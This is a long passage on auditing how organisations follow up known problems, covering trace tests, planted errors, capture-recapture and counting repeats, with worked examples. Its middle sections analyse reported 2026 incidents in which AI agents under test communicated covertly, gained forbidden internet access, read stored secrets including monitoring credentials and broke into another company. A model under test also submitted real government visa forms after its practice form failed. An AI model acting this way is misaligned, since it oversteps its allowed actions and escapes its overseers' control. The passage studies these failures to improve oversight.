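Many large companies have tried prediction markets, and most stopped after a short trial. Yagudin and colleagues blame clumsy software, the difficulty of writing useful questions, and the disruption that markets cause among colleagues. If 20 employees earning $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, that question costs $1,000 to $40,000. An accurate market can also embarrass managers who have promised to meet a deadline, and some employees will lose to their colleagues.

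Sempere and Yagudin are much surer that companies abandon prediction markets than they are of the reasons. Sempere thinks a valuable method would have spread, while Yagudin points out that many good management techniques never spread. They advised Upstart against a company-wide market and preferred smaller experiments, including the Delphi method. They run a forecasting consultancy, so they have some financial interest in the alternatives.

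Google's later experience supports the view that accuracy was not the main obstacle. Its first prediction market closed after its founders left, and employees started another, Gleangen, in 2020. According to *Mantic Monday*, anyone could write a question, and most people wrote them badly. Schwartz (2024) reports in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that Gleangen attracted plenty of predictions, but it was hard to turn them into something decision-makers could use.

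Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, but AI has since removed much of that cost. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions. But decisions often depend on conditional questions, such as how much an extra engineer would reduce the chance of a delay, and Alexander says it is still unclear how well AI answers these. An AI system also can't report a supplier's private warning of a delay unless someone gives it that information.

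Cheaper forecasts make it easier to test whether they affect decisions. Cowgill and Zitzewitz wanted to choose at random which of Google's goals would have a prediction market and compare the results, but they gave up because Google had too few suitable goals for them to detect any plausible effect. A company could instead give forecasts to a random half of its project managers immediately and to the rest a month later, then count how many in each group changed a budget, deadline or staffing plan during that month. Even a hospital with a single project can ask its director to write down, before seeing the forecast, what probability of delay would justify keeping the old software.

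## Tracing what happened to known problems

A hospital can check whether a forecast changed a decision by asking its director to name a threshold before seeing the forecast. A *trace test* checks this for findings of any kind. An auditor can follow a sample of findings forward to see what happened to them, or start from a sample of decisions and failures and work back to what people in the organisation already knew. Only the forward test can estimate the share of findings that get lost, but the backward test can uncover knowledge that nobody wrote down.

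### Following findings forward

The auditor starts with a list of findings from every source, including incident reports, red-team results, reviewers' recommendations and complaints. They should be old enough for the organisation to have had time to act. Findings from 6 to 18 months ago would suit most hospitals, but two months may be enough for an AI developer that tests new models every few weeks. The auditor picks about 30 at random and fills in a row for each. Four rows from a hospital might look like this:

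| Finding | When it reached someone with authority | Decision | What changed | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scanner team confused two patients with the same surname | Day 6, head of imaging | Fit interlocks | Interlocks work on all four scanners | Completed and checked |
| Night staff share logins | Day 21, medical director | Accept the risk until new software arrives in March | Nothing | Decided, with a reason |
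| A pump alarm is too quiet to hear from the corridor | Day 9, head of equipment | Replace 12 pumps | Five new pumps arrived | Repair |
| The pharmacy leaves labels off some syringes | Never | None | Nothing | A ward manager's inbox |

The auditor needs to see the change as well as the record of it. If the tracking system lists five new pumps, someone should go to the ward and find them.

The auditor should also decide beforehand what counts as lost. A reasonable rule is that a finding is lost if it never reached anyone with authority, or if somebody agreed to act on it but nobody did. The pump and the labels are lost under this rule, but the shared logins are not, because a director made a decision and gave a reason. If staff closed a finding as a duplicate, the auditor should trace the original. If nobody can produce the record of a finding, it counts as lost.

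### Findings that nobody marked as important

The decision about whether a finding is serious is one of the handoffs the test should examine. It is often made on the day the finding arrives, with little information. If auditors sample only findings that were rated serious, they will miss any that were wrongly rated minor.

General Motors (GM) misjudged a deadly fault at this point. From about 2004, drivers and GM's own staff reported that the ignition switch in some small cars could slip out of position and cut the engine. Engineers classed this as a customer convenience issue because the driver could still steer and brake. They did not realise that the slip also disabled the airbags. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2005, an auditor who sampled only the problems GM's engineers had classed as safety issues would have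 missed the switch.

One solution is to sample serious and other findings separately, but the auditor must then weight the results by each group's share of all findings. Suppose a hospital has 400 findings, 40 of which staff marked as serious. The auditor traces 15 serious findings and finds that none were lost, then traces 15 of the other 360 and finds that five were lost, or 33 percent. Combining the samples gives a loss rate of 17 percent (five out of 30), but the unmarked findings make up 90 percent of the total, so the best estimate for the whole hospital is 0.9 × 33, or 30 percent.

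Some findings never enter a tracking system and may exist only in a chat message, a researcher's notes or somebody's memory. The auditor can ask 20 members of staff to each name a problem they knew about three months ago, and trace these problems too. This sample isn't random, so its results belong in a separate count.

### What a sample of 30 can prove

The rough limit used for the scanner interlock, 3 divided by the number of consecutive passes, also applies to findings. An auditor who finds no losses in a random sample of 30 findings can be 95 percent confident only that the true loss rate is below about 10 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes a sample of about 300 findings with no losses.

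Samples that do contain losses also give imprecise estimates. If 3 of the 30 findings are lost, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent, and if 10 are lost, from 17 to 53 percent. The second result is still enough to show a serious problem, so a small trace test is more useful for detecting a bad process than for confirming that one works. It is a poor way to rank departments, because if one loses 3 of 15 findings and another loses 6 of 15, the difference could easily be chance.

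### Timing each handoff

A finding can reach the right person too late to be useful. The auditor should therefore record the date of every step, taking it from emails, tickets or logs where possible, and calculate how long each handoff took.

Calculations of how long findings take to reach a manager have to include those still waiting. Suppose six of ten findings arrived after 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 days, and the other four have not arrived after 90 days. The average for the six is six days, which looks excellent but leaves out the four still waiting. The median for all ten is nine days. Managers who see only the average may even think the process is improving when more findings get stuck, because the slowest ones are not counted. The share of all findings that arrive within a fixed time, such as 30 days, is harder to misread.

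It also helps to separate waiting time from working time. If a report spends three weeks in a queue and two hours with an analyst, a faster method of analysis will barely shorten the total time.

How long a handoff should take depends on how soon the hazard could cause harm. A month may be acceptable for a mislabelled form but not for a flaw that AI agents can exploit again the next day.

### Drupsteen's five phases

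Linda Drupsteen, who led the 2013 survey of Dutch safety professionals, later wrote a doctoral thesis on how organisations follow up incidents, *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents* (Drupsteen-Sint, 2014). The thesis divides the process into five phases containing 13 steps, slightly more than in the survey. The model is based on Plan-Do-Check-Act, a standard quality-management cycle, and corresponds closely to the six steps of the error-correction loop.

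| Drupsteen's phase | Steps of the loop | Evidence an auditor can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Noticed, reported | A dated report |
| Investigating and analysing | Analysed | A written analysis with evidence for each cause |
| Planning interventions | Decided on | A decision, an owner and a deadline |
| Intervening | Fixed | The change itself, where people do the work |
| Evaluating | Checked | The result of a test, and its date |

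Drupsteen used the model in a survey and three exploratory case studies. The main bottlenecks were in planning and evaluation, so many organisations made little effective use of their investigations' findings. Even a minor problem at one step held back every later step. Three case studies are too few to show how common this is, and the survey measured opinions, so a trace test is useful for checking whether an organisation's own records show the same pattern.

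A trace shows where a finding stopped, but not why. For that, Drupsteen-Sint drew on seven group interviews in industrial and construction organisations, which produced five kinds of cause:

- lack of time;
- fear of negative consequences;
- people's beliefs about incidents and how the work is done;
- lack of knowledge or skill;
- lack of urgency.

An auditor could ask the last person who had each lost finding which of these reasons applied. If six of eight people say they had no time, a better form won't help much. People may be reluctant to admit they were afraid, so someone outside their line of management should ask. Drupsteen also distinguishes fixing one step from fixing an underlying cause. A reminder about deadlines might improve planning, but fear or overwork will cause trouble at every step.

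The last part of the thesis proposes signs that an organisation is likely to learn, including openness, management commitment and systems for sharing information. These signs can be assessed before anything goes wrong, but an organisation could score well on all of them and still lose track of findings.

### Working backward from decisions and failures

A backward trace starts with the information the decision-makers had. The auditor then searches tickets, emails and meeting notes for anyone else who knew something relevant, and interviews people close to the work who may have written nothing down. For each person, the auditor records what they knew and when, whom they told, and what they had the authority to do.

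The sample should include decisions that turned out well, because failures alone can't show whether warnings distinguished bad projects from good ones. If 12 of 20 failed projects had an earlier warning, but so did 11 of 20 successful ones, a sample of failures would make the managers look careless even though warnings were almost as common among the successes. Acting on every warning would have stopped many good projects.

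### A backward trace of the OpenAI incident

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good case to trace because OpenAI has published many dates for it. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, and the rest from its summary published the same day. The third column is partly inference, because OpenAI hasn't said exactly who had the power to stop what.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | What they could decide | What is not public |
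|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | To alert security staff, or ask for a pause in training | Which team it was, whom it told and how serious it thought this was |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigated an alert and traced it to agents in a hacking test who were using a message board | To stop the test, or tell senior staff | Why they advised against stopping, and who received the advice |
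| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Their leaders did not know about the message board | To keep hacking tests off until someone could explain the agents' behaviour | Whether they looked at the record from 27 June, and who approved the restart on 7 July |
| 11 July | Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew that agents had broken into Hugging Face | Nothing, without a warning | Whether staff missed any alerts that week |
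| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked whether it affected OpenAI's data | To check whether their own agents were responsible | Whether anyone suggested this |
| 19–20 July | An alert led security staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and a day later they linked the agents to Hugging Face | To stop the tests, contain the agents and tell Hugging Face, all of which they did | How they spent the hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests |

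The 5 July entry is the most revealing. The leaders in charge of the response did not know that the message board existed, although an internal team had seen it in use about 40 days earlier and on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. The leaders treated the incident as a compromised service and repaired it, and testing resumed two days later. If they had known that agents were using the service to help one another, they might have asked what the agents would do once it came back.

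The observation in late May was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in. The model behind most of the attack was trained while agents had access to the message board and the internet. A pause in late May might have limited what that model learned, but stopping one test on 27 June would not have undone what it had already learned. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists late May among OpenAI's missed chances. The outside investigators could not examine the May observation because the period they had agreed to study began on 26 June.

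OpenAI partly explains these failures by saying that AI agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that a response may need several specialist teams. A research team could easily have seen the message board as an interesting result rather than something to report. OpenAI also planned to clarify who can pause an activity, which suggests this was unclear before. The technical report says on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, so the decision may have belonged to someone else.

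The published dates allow a rough measurement of the delays:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the board, 12 May | A team notices an agent using it, about 26 May | About 2 weeks |
| The team notices | Incident leaders learn of the board | More than 40 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI links them to it, 20 July | 9 days |
| Alert on 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Staff begin stopping the tests, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |

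The longest delay came after somebody had noticed the problem, so faster detection alone would not have been enough. Even the shortest delay had consequences. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that agents were able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets on 19 July, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. According to OpenAI's timeline, this happened after the alert and before staff began stopping the tests.

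At the handoff on 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer", according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Whoever made the call was trying to find out whether OpenAI was a victim. Someone who knew that agents had been getting onto the internet since May might have asked whether OpenAI's own agents were involved, and could have asked two days before the alert.

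### The warning to executives

Another warning did reach people with authority. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the break-in. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time, and the employees say the company added no security measures. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Marcus (2026) reproduces the opening of the New York Times story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

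A trace would show that this finding reached the executives and stopped at their decision. A better reporting channel, the remedy for late May, would only have delivered the same emails to the same people. The company could instead require anyone who overrules a safety warning to record the reason and the risk they are accepting. But the emails raised a general concern about monitoring, and the published extracts don't show that they predicted agents would cooperate or attack another company.

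### Guarding against hindsight

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Whether the staff on duty made a bad decision on 27 June depends heavily on what else they were dealing with. OpenAI hasn't said how many alerts they received that week, how many turned out to be harmless, or how often they stopped a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning, so outsiders can't reconstruct the choice as it looked at the time.

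Staff investigated the 27 June alert and correctly worked out that agents were using a message board. A flood of alerts is therefore a weaker excuse than it would be if they had missed this one. A heavy workload might still explain why they didn't take it further, and hacking tests are meant to produce activity that looks like hacking.

An auditor with access to the records could test this by mixing the file from 27 June with 20 others from the same month, removing anything that reveals what happened later, and asking experienced responders from another company which files they would have escalated. The auditor would need to choose responders who hadn't followed the case in the news. If most of them passed over the June file, the fault lay more in the rules or the training than in the people on duty.

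The auditor should also work out how much of managers' time a better rule would have taken. Suppose the rule had been to tell a senior manager whenever agents that should be isolated were found communicating. If it had applied to three of June's alerts, it would have taken little time, and its absence would be hard to defend. If it had applied to 300, managers would soon have stopped reading the messages.

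A forward trace could show how often OpenAI loses findings, which even a perfect backward trace of this incident could not. There seem to be enough cases for a forward trace. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators detailed information about these cases. If an auditor traced 30 of 80 cases at random and found none lost, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that no more than six of the 80 were lost. This limit is tighter than usual because the sample would cover a large part of the total.

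The complaint also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the problem only after Hugging Face informed it. But OpenAI's technical report says the company learned of it from its own alert on 19 July, and that staff contacted Hugging Face the next day about stolen credentials they had found. Dated messages between the two companies would probably show which account is correct.

### Columbia and General Motors

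The engineers working on the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, in January 2003, got further than OpenAI's internal team apparently did. The day after launch, they saw on film that a piece of foam had hit the left wing. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which would have required help from the US military. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about the requests and asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. She could not find one and had the request withdrawn without speaking to the engineers who were assessing the damage.

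Someone who could decide had received the question but not the reasons behind it. A rule requiring managers to speak to the person who raised a safety concern before rejecting it might have helped. It would not have helped at OpenAI on 5 July, because the leaders did not know there was a message board.

General Motors made an early mistake by classing the ignition fault as an inconvenience, but a later handoff also failed. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number. Other GM staff who later investigated why airbags had failed to open could not understand why the problem seemed to affect only older cars, since the records showed the same switch in all of them. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in one of the cars took apart switches from different years and found that they differed.

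## Planting errors and estimating what was missed

A trace test starts from something that somebody noticed, even if nobody wrote it down. Searching an organisation's records cannot reveal errors that nobody noticed. If a hospital has recorded 58 faults, its files would look the same whether it had missed two more or 200 more.

An auditor can estimate how many errors an organisation missed in two ways. In a *planted-error test*, the auditor inserts harmless errors and counts how many the organisation finds and corrects. In *capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count wild animals, the auditor uses the overlap between two separate searches to estimate how many errors both missed.

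### Planting errors and following them

Planted errors must be harmless but resemble ones the organisation makes. In a hospital, the auditor might create an invented patient with two different dates of birth, or put an expired inspection sticker on a pump used only for training. A wrong label on a real drug would be a bad choice, even if the auditor planned to remove it quickly.

Someone with authority over the whole area, such as the medical director, should approve the list of planted errors. Staff should agree to the tests in general, without knowing when they will happen, and be told that nobody will be punished for missing an error. The auditor also needs a rule for when to stop a test, for example if a real patient's care could depend on the error or a manager is about to spend money because of it. Somebody on duty should always have the full list, and the auditor should remove every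 error at the end, including those nobody found.

Suppose the auditor plants 20 errors and follows each one along the loop:

| Step | Errors that got this far | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 20 | – |
| Noticed | 14 | 70% |
| Reported | 10 | 71% |
| Reached someone with authority | 9 | 90% |
| Corrected | 4 | 44% |

The hospital corrected 20 percent of the errors. Staff failed to notice six of the 20, and managers failed to correct five of the nine that reached them. The largest proportional loss therefore came after managers knew about the errors. If staff had noticed all 20 and the other rates had stayed the same, the hospital would have corrected about six. If managers had corrected every error that reached them, it would have corrected nine.

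With only nine errors at the last step, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent, so the auditor should repeat the test before deciding which step is weakest. The test is also a poor measure of how well the hospital analyses causes, because the auditor caused the planted errors.

### What happens after someone notices

*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes a test in which researchers planted errors in CT scans and asked five radiation therapists to approve the scans for treatment planning. Four therapists dealt with every error correctly. The fifth pointed out all the errors aloud and understood the danger, but was distracted and approved every scan. An auditor who saw only the approvals might have concluded that this therapist had missed the errors and needed training in reading scans.

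The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, had a similar problem on a much larger scale. Its testers pose as passengers and try to smuggle weapons and fake bombs past the screeners. GAO (2019) found that TSA's inspection office had submitted nine weaknesses to an internal process for fixing them. By September 2018, TSA had closed one, which took two years. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years, and three had waited four to seven months for an office to take responsibility.

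GAO (2008) had already reported that TSA had no systematic way to make sure it considered its testers' recommendations. According to the updates in GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA now has to assign each weakness an owner within 60 days, review progress every quarter and tell its leaders about missed deadlines. GAO closed its recommendations on the basis of these rules, but having the rules doesn't show that TSA now fixes weaknesses faster.

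Google uses planned failures to test whether its staff can respond to an emergency. O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* dates Google's disaster-testing programme to 2006. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an insider's account in Communications of the ACM, describes a simulated earthquake that cut off Google's headquarters. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. When Google repeated the drill, more than 100 people found the plan, and Google discovered that the call could hold only 40.

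In another exercise, staff at a data centre had to buy diesel during a simulated power cut, without the managers who normally approved spending. They didn't know where to find the emergency procedure, and one offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

Google requires experts from several departments to review each test, and every test needs a plan for reversing it. A command centre watches all the tests and can intervene. Teams can exempt a service they already know would fail, but Google counts it as having failed. Despite these precautions, the exercises have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Each exercise takes hundreds of staff several days.

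An AI developer could test the handoff that failed at OpenAI in May 2026 with a much smaller exercise. A test agent could leave a harmless message where agents are not supposed to communicate, and the auditor could measure how much time passes before someone who can stop a run hears about it.

### When people recognise the test

Crime laboratories have to test their analysts, but the analysts usually know which samples are tests and may behave differently than in ordinary casework (*Blind testing in firearms*). In *blind proficiency testing*, analysts receive the test samples as if they were real evidence. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on blind samples than on declared ones.

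Hundl and colleagues describe a programme that began in 2015 at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police. Its quality staff invent cases and submit the evidence through the police property room. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 tests, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. One examiner correctly guessed that a gun was a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. Other clues included forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer, a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it.

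The quality staff began to write more messily, sometimes with the wrong hand, and obtained real drugs and guns that the police were about to destroy. They also stopped giving similar drug samples to analysts who sat near each other. Analysts who spot a test and explain how they did so get a Starbucks gift card, while those who guess wrong pay $1. The reward encourages analysts to look for tests, but it also helps the laboratory learn which results to set aside.

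The laboratory had 810 successes and no failures, excluding the 51 tests that examiners recognised and the 40 firearms checks in which they knew they were taking part. By the rule of 3 divided by *n*, its true failure rate on such tests was probably below 0.4 percent. But that figure combines very different kinds of work. The firearms section had only 22 unrecognised tests, so the same rule gives it a limit of about 13 percent.

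A result could also be satisfactory even though a request had been missed. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination. The laboratory responded by having the technicians who deliver the evidence also check whether the box is ticked, which, like any double check, is a weak action.

At airports, the people running the tests sometimes gave them away. GAO watched one test where the local official in charge stood at the checkpoint, and a screener elsewhere said testers always used the same bag. When testers from headquarters tried the same scenarios, screeners at checkpoints caught fewer of the hidden items. The rates are classified, but the gap was larger than TSA's standard allowed.

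TSA told airports to vary the times of tests and to stop recruiting testers from the airport being tested. Its inspection office tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, before word can spread. In 2020 TSA also introduced specially trained teams and standard test items because it had decided that its earlier results were too unreliable to describe the whole country.

### Realistic errors and staff trust

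Even a test that people don't recognise as a test can be too easy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines declared tests from a commercial supplier whose president has acknowledged pressure from customers to make them easier. Firearms examiners usually make errors on 1 percent or fewer of the questions in these tests. In a 2023 test, however, they had to say whether any of four bullets came from a particular gun, and none did. One bullet was obviously different, but for the other three, 19 percent of the answers were false matches and nearly half were "inconclusive".

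The examiners' professional association attributed the errors to the examiners' decisions. Scurich and Albright also blame weaknesses in the tests and in the field's normal practice. In either case, a single error rate from an easy test is a poor guide to performance on harder work. Organisations that plant errors should therefore vary the difficulty and report the results for each level separately.

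In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting errors in a program to estimate how many real ones it contained. If testers find half the planted errors and 30 real ones, the program should contain about 60 real errors. But John Musa and colleagues objected in the 1980s that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. If the testers had found only a quarter of the real errors, the program would contain 120.

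One remedy is to plant errors that people once made by accident. These are more realistic, but somebody eventually found each of them, so the test will probably overstate how many errors the organisation notices. This matters less when the auditor is comparing two safeguards, because both can be tested on the same errors. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, for example, the share of physicists who detected a wrongly scaled radiation dose rose from 25 to 75 percent when they used a checklist.

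Staff may also see planted errors as traps, and the consequences of failure affect how they respond. Under American law, an airport screener who fails a covert test can't do that task again until they have been retrained, which gives colleagues a reason to warn one another. Houston introduced its tests one section at a time, and its analysts can cite the results when they testify in court. An organisation with less trust among its staff could begin by publishing only the totals for each step of the loop and giving individuals their own results privately.

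### Estimating what two searches missed

Capture-recapture needs no artificial errors. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then later catch a second group. If many of the second group have marks, the first catch must have included a large share of the population.

A hospital could treat staff reports as one catch and an outside review of patient records as the other, provided that both cover the same wards and dates. Suppose staff reported 40 faults and the reviewers found 30, with 12 in common. Staff had therefore reported 12 of the reviewers' 30 faults, or 40 percent. If they also reported 40 percent of all faults, then their 40 reports came from a total of 100:

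40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together, the two searches found 58 different faults (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 remain unfound.

This formula tends to overestimate when the numbers are small. Douglas Chapman's correction adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result:

(41 × 31 / 13) − 1 ≈ 97

By the corrected estimate, about 39 faults remain unfound. The usual 95 percent range for the total is roughly 65 to 130, so the hospital should not treat 97 as a precise count. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* used Chapman's formula to estimate how many infections official surveillance had missed. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated software inspections by two people and found that the formula was the best of six methods for deciding whether to inspect again.

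An auditor has to check each list against the other. The US inspector general's study of patient harm can't provide this kind of estimate, because the inspector general's office asked hospitals only about events its own reviewers had found. The calculation would also need the events that hospitals recorded and the reviewers missed.

### Why the estimate is often too low

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, but staff and reviewers often notice the same kinds of fault. Suppose a hospital has 100 faults, half of them easy to see. Staff and reviewers each find 60 percent of the easy faults and 10 percent of the hard ones. Each finds 35 faults, and on average they have 18.5 in common. The formula gives a total of about 66, which implies that about 15 faults remain to be found, when the true number is nearly 50. The estimate also leaves out any faults that neither search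 could detect.

The estimate will instead be too high if the two searches tend to find different kinds of error. If staff mostly report broken equipment while reviewers look mainly for drug errors, for example, the overlap will be small. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because you cannot tell from two alone whether they are independent. The hospital could add patients' complaints as a third.

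False findings also inflate the estimate. If six of the reviewers' 30 faults were false, the simple formula would give 40 × 24 / 12, or 80, instead of 100. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an AI had helped to produce. They searched the text for places where one file relied on another and compared the matches with a complete index. About 18 percent of the matches were false, and the resulting estimate was 22 percent too high. The auditor should therefore confirm the findings on both lists before calculating the estimate.

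Tests on software documents with known errors suggest that underestimation is the more common problem. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested formulas on data from NASA professionals who inspected documents that each contained 15 to 29 known errors. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas was reliable enough for practical use. With three inspectors, the formula they considered best typically underestimated the total by 27 percent. Formulas that allowed for some errors being harder to find than others worked better once there were at least four inspectors.

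The bias doesn't always go in the same direction. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* tested the method on errors people had made naturally in a course project. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they still helped show whether another inspection was worthwhile. There is less evidence from everyday use. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found that researchers had mostly evaluated the formulas and that the field needed more experience of applying them.

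A hospital that confirms its findings and estimates that 39 faults remain has a good reason to search again, but an estimate of three is a much weaker reason to stop, especially if both searches rely on people who notice the same things.

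## Counting repeated errors

An organisation also needs to know how many of its errors are repeats, and that number depends heavily on which events it treats as the same error.

### Outcome, mechanism or condition

Two events can share an outcome, a mechanism or an underlying condition. The outcome is what finally went wrong, such as a patient receiving the wrong lens. The mechanism is the series of steps that led to it. The condition is whatever made those steps possible, and the same condition can contribute to accidents that look quite different.

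The two wrong-lens operations at the same hospital had the same outcome but different mechanisms. In the first, an assistant brought the wrong lens, and in the second, the surgeon chose the wrong one. The operations may also have shared a condition, if nobody at the operating table could tell one lens from another.

Outcomes are the easiest to count and the closest to what patients care about, but counting them groups together events that no single fix could have prevented. Conditions can also be too broad, because almost any two accidents share one as vague as "poor communication". The mechanism is usually the best choice for judging a corrective action. A practical test is whether the fix for the earlier event, if it had worked as intended, would have prevented the later one.

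The organisation should write down its rule for what counts as a repeat before it counts anything, and have two people apply it separately. Otherwise, a manager whose appraisal depends on the number of repeats may use small differences between events to classify each one as new.

A recurrence is a repeat error only if the organisation already knew the cause. If nobody noticed the earlier event, the organisation failed at detecting errors rather than at learning from them.

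### Anthropic's visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models under test had taken unintended actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these actions into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the organisations affected, but a State Department spokesman said that a model had submitted visa applications, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026).

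The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. According to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), when the practice page failed to load or the model closed it, the model went to the department's live site and submitted the real form. It did this once in May and 19 times in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). All 20 applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

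| What counts as the same error | Events | Recurrences after the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: an unwanted visa application reaches the State Department | 20 applications | 19 |
| Mechanism: the practice form is unavailable, so the model uses the real one | 2 if each month was one episode, 20 if each application came from a separate run | 1 to 19 |
| Condition: a model under test can act on live websites | The 20 applications, a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic's other cases | At least 20 |

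The number of repeat errors, in the strict sense, could be zero. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the department had processed none of the 20 applications when reviewers found them. This suggests that the May application went unnoticed until after the August ones. If so, Anthropic had no chance to learn from it before the August applications.

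Counting by condition changes the answer. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, attributed them partly to weak operational security and partly to two tendencies in the models that the company had already described. One was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that files a real visa application to finish a practice exercise seems to show a mild form of the same tendency.

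There are reasons not to group these cases. A misconfiguration had connected the hacking tests to the internet, and Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe. The August applications seem to repeat a known condition but not a known mechanism. That is enough reason to ask whether the changes Anthropic made in August covered tests unrelated to hacking.

New federal guidance could make such cases easier to compare. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a control incident under the guidance occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident, and hopes that a body of reports will show which failures recur. To show this, each report would have to record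 the mechanism and the condition separately, because the federal definition covers many mechanisms.

### Repeats within 20 days

Software companies have enough incidents to study recurrence closely. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined a year of incidents at a Microsoft email service that delivers about 150 billion messages a day. Experienced engineers had assigned each of the 653 incidents to a root-cause category. The category was new in 163 cases and had been seen before in the other 490, or 75 percent. Of the recurring incidents, 93.8 percent came back within 20 days.

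Many of these repeats probably happened before anyone had finished the repair, so they may not mean that the company learns very little. Engineers on call try to restore the service first, perhaps by restarting it, and the permanent fix comes later. One category had 22 incidents within a week in which a network problem cut off the system that checks users' identities. These could be one continuing fault that set off 22 alerts. In another category, customers blocked a queue of messages 11 times in 15 days by entering an invalid setting.

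Chen and colleagues suggest three reasons for the repeats: engineers had not resolved the original cause, the system had a wider weakness that nobody had addressed, or the service depended on another one that often failed. An unresolved cause may mean that engineers misunderstood the fault or only that they needed another week. The Microsoft figure cannot separate these, but an organisation can do so by comparing the date of each repeat with the history of the fix:

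| When the error returned | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Before the deadline for the fix | An unfinished fix, and perhaps a need for better temporary protection |
| After the deadline, with no fix in place | A failure to carry out the decision |
| After someone made the fix but before anyone tested it | A fix that may not work |
| After the fix had passed its test | A poor test, a wrong diagnosis or a safeguard that has since stopped working |

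An early repeat can still be serious, as it was when OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet in July 2026. The damage would have been the same whether the fix was late or wrong.

The 93.8 percent also depends on how the engineers drew their categories. The "code regression" category, whose listed cause is a bug in the code, contains 15 incidents that could be 15 unrelated bugs. A single year of data also over-represents short gaps between repeats. An error that returns after 14 months looks new, while a fault that causes 22 incidents in a week adds 21 short gaps. The study is good evidence that repeats at this service came in bursts, but it cannot show how often engineers forgot old lessons.

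### Why the count can change by itself

A hospital that changes how it follows up incidents should divide the number of repeat errors by *exposure*, the number of occasions on which the error could have happened. Repeats can fall just because exposure fell. If staff confused patients 12 times in 60,000 scans before the change and 7 times in 35,000 scans after it, the rate was 2 per 10,000 in both periods.

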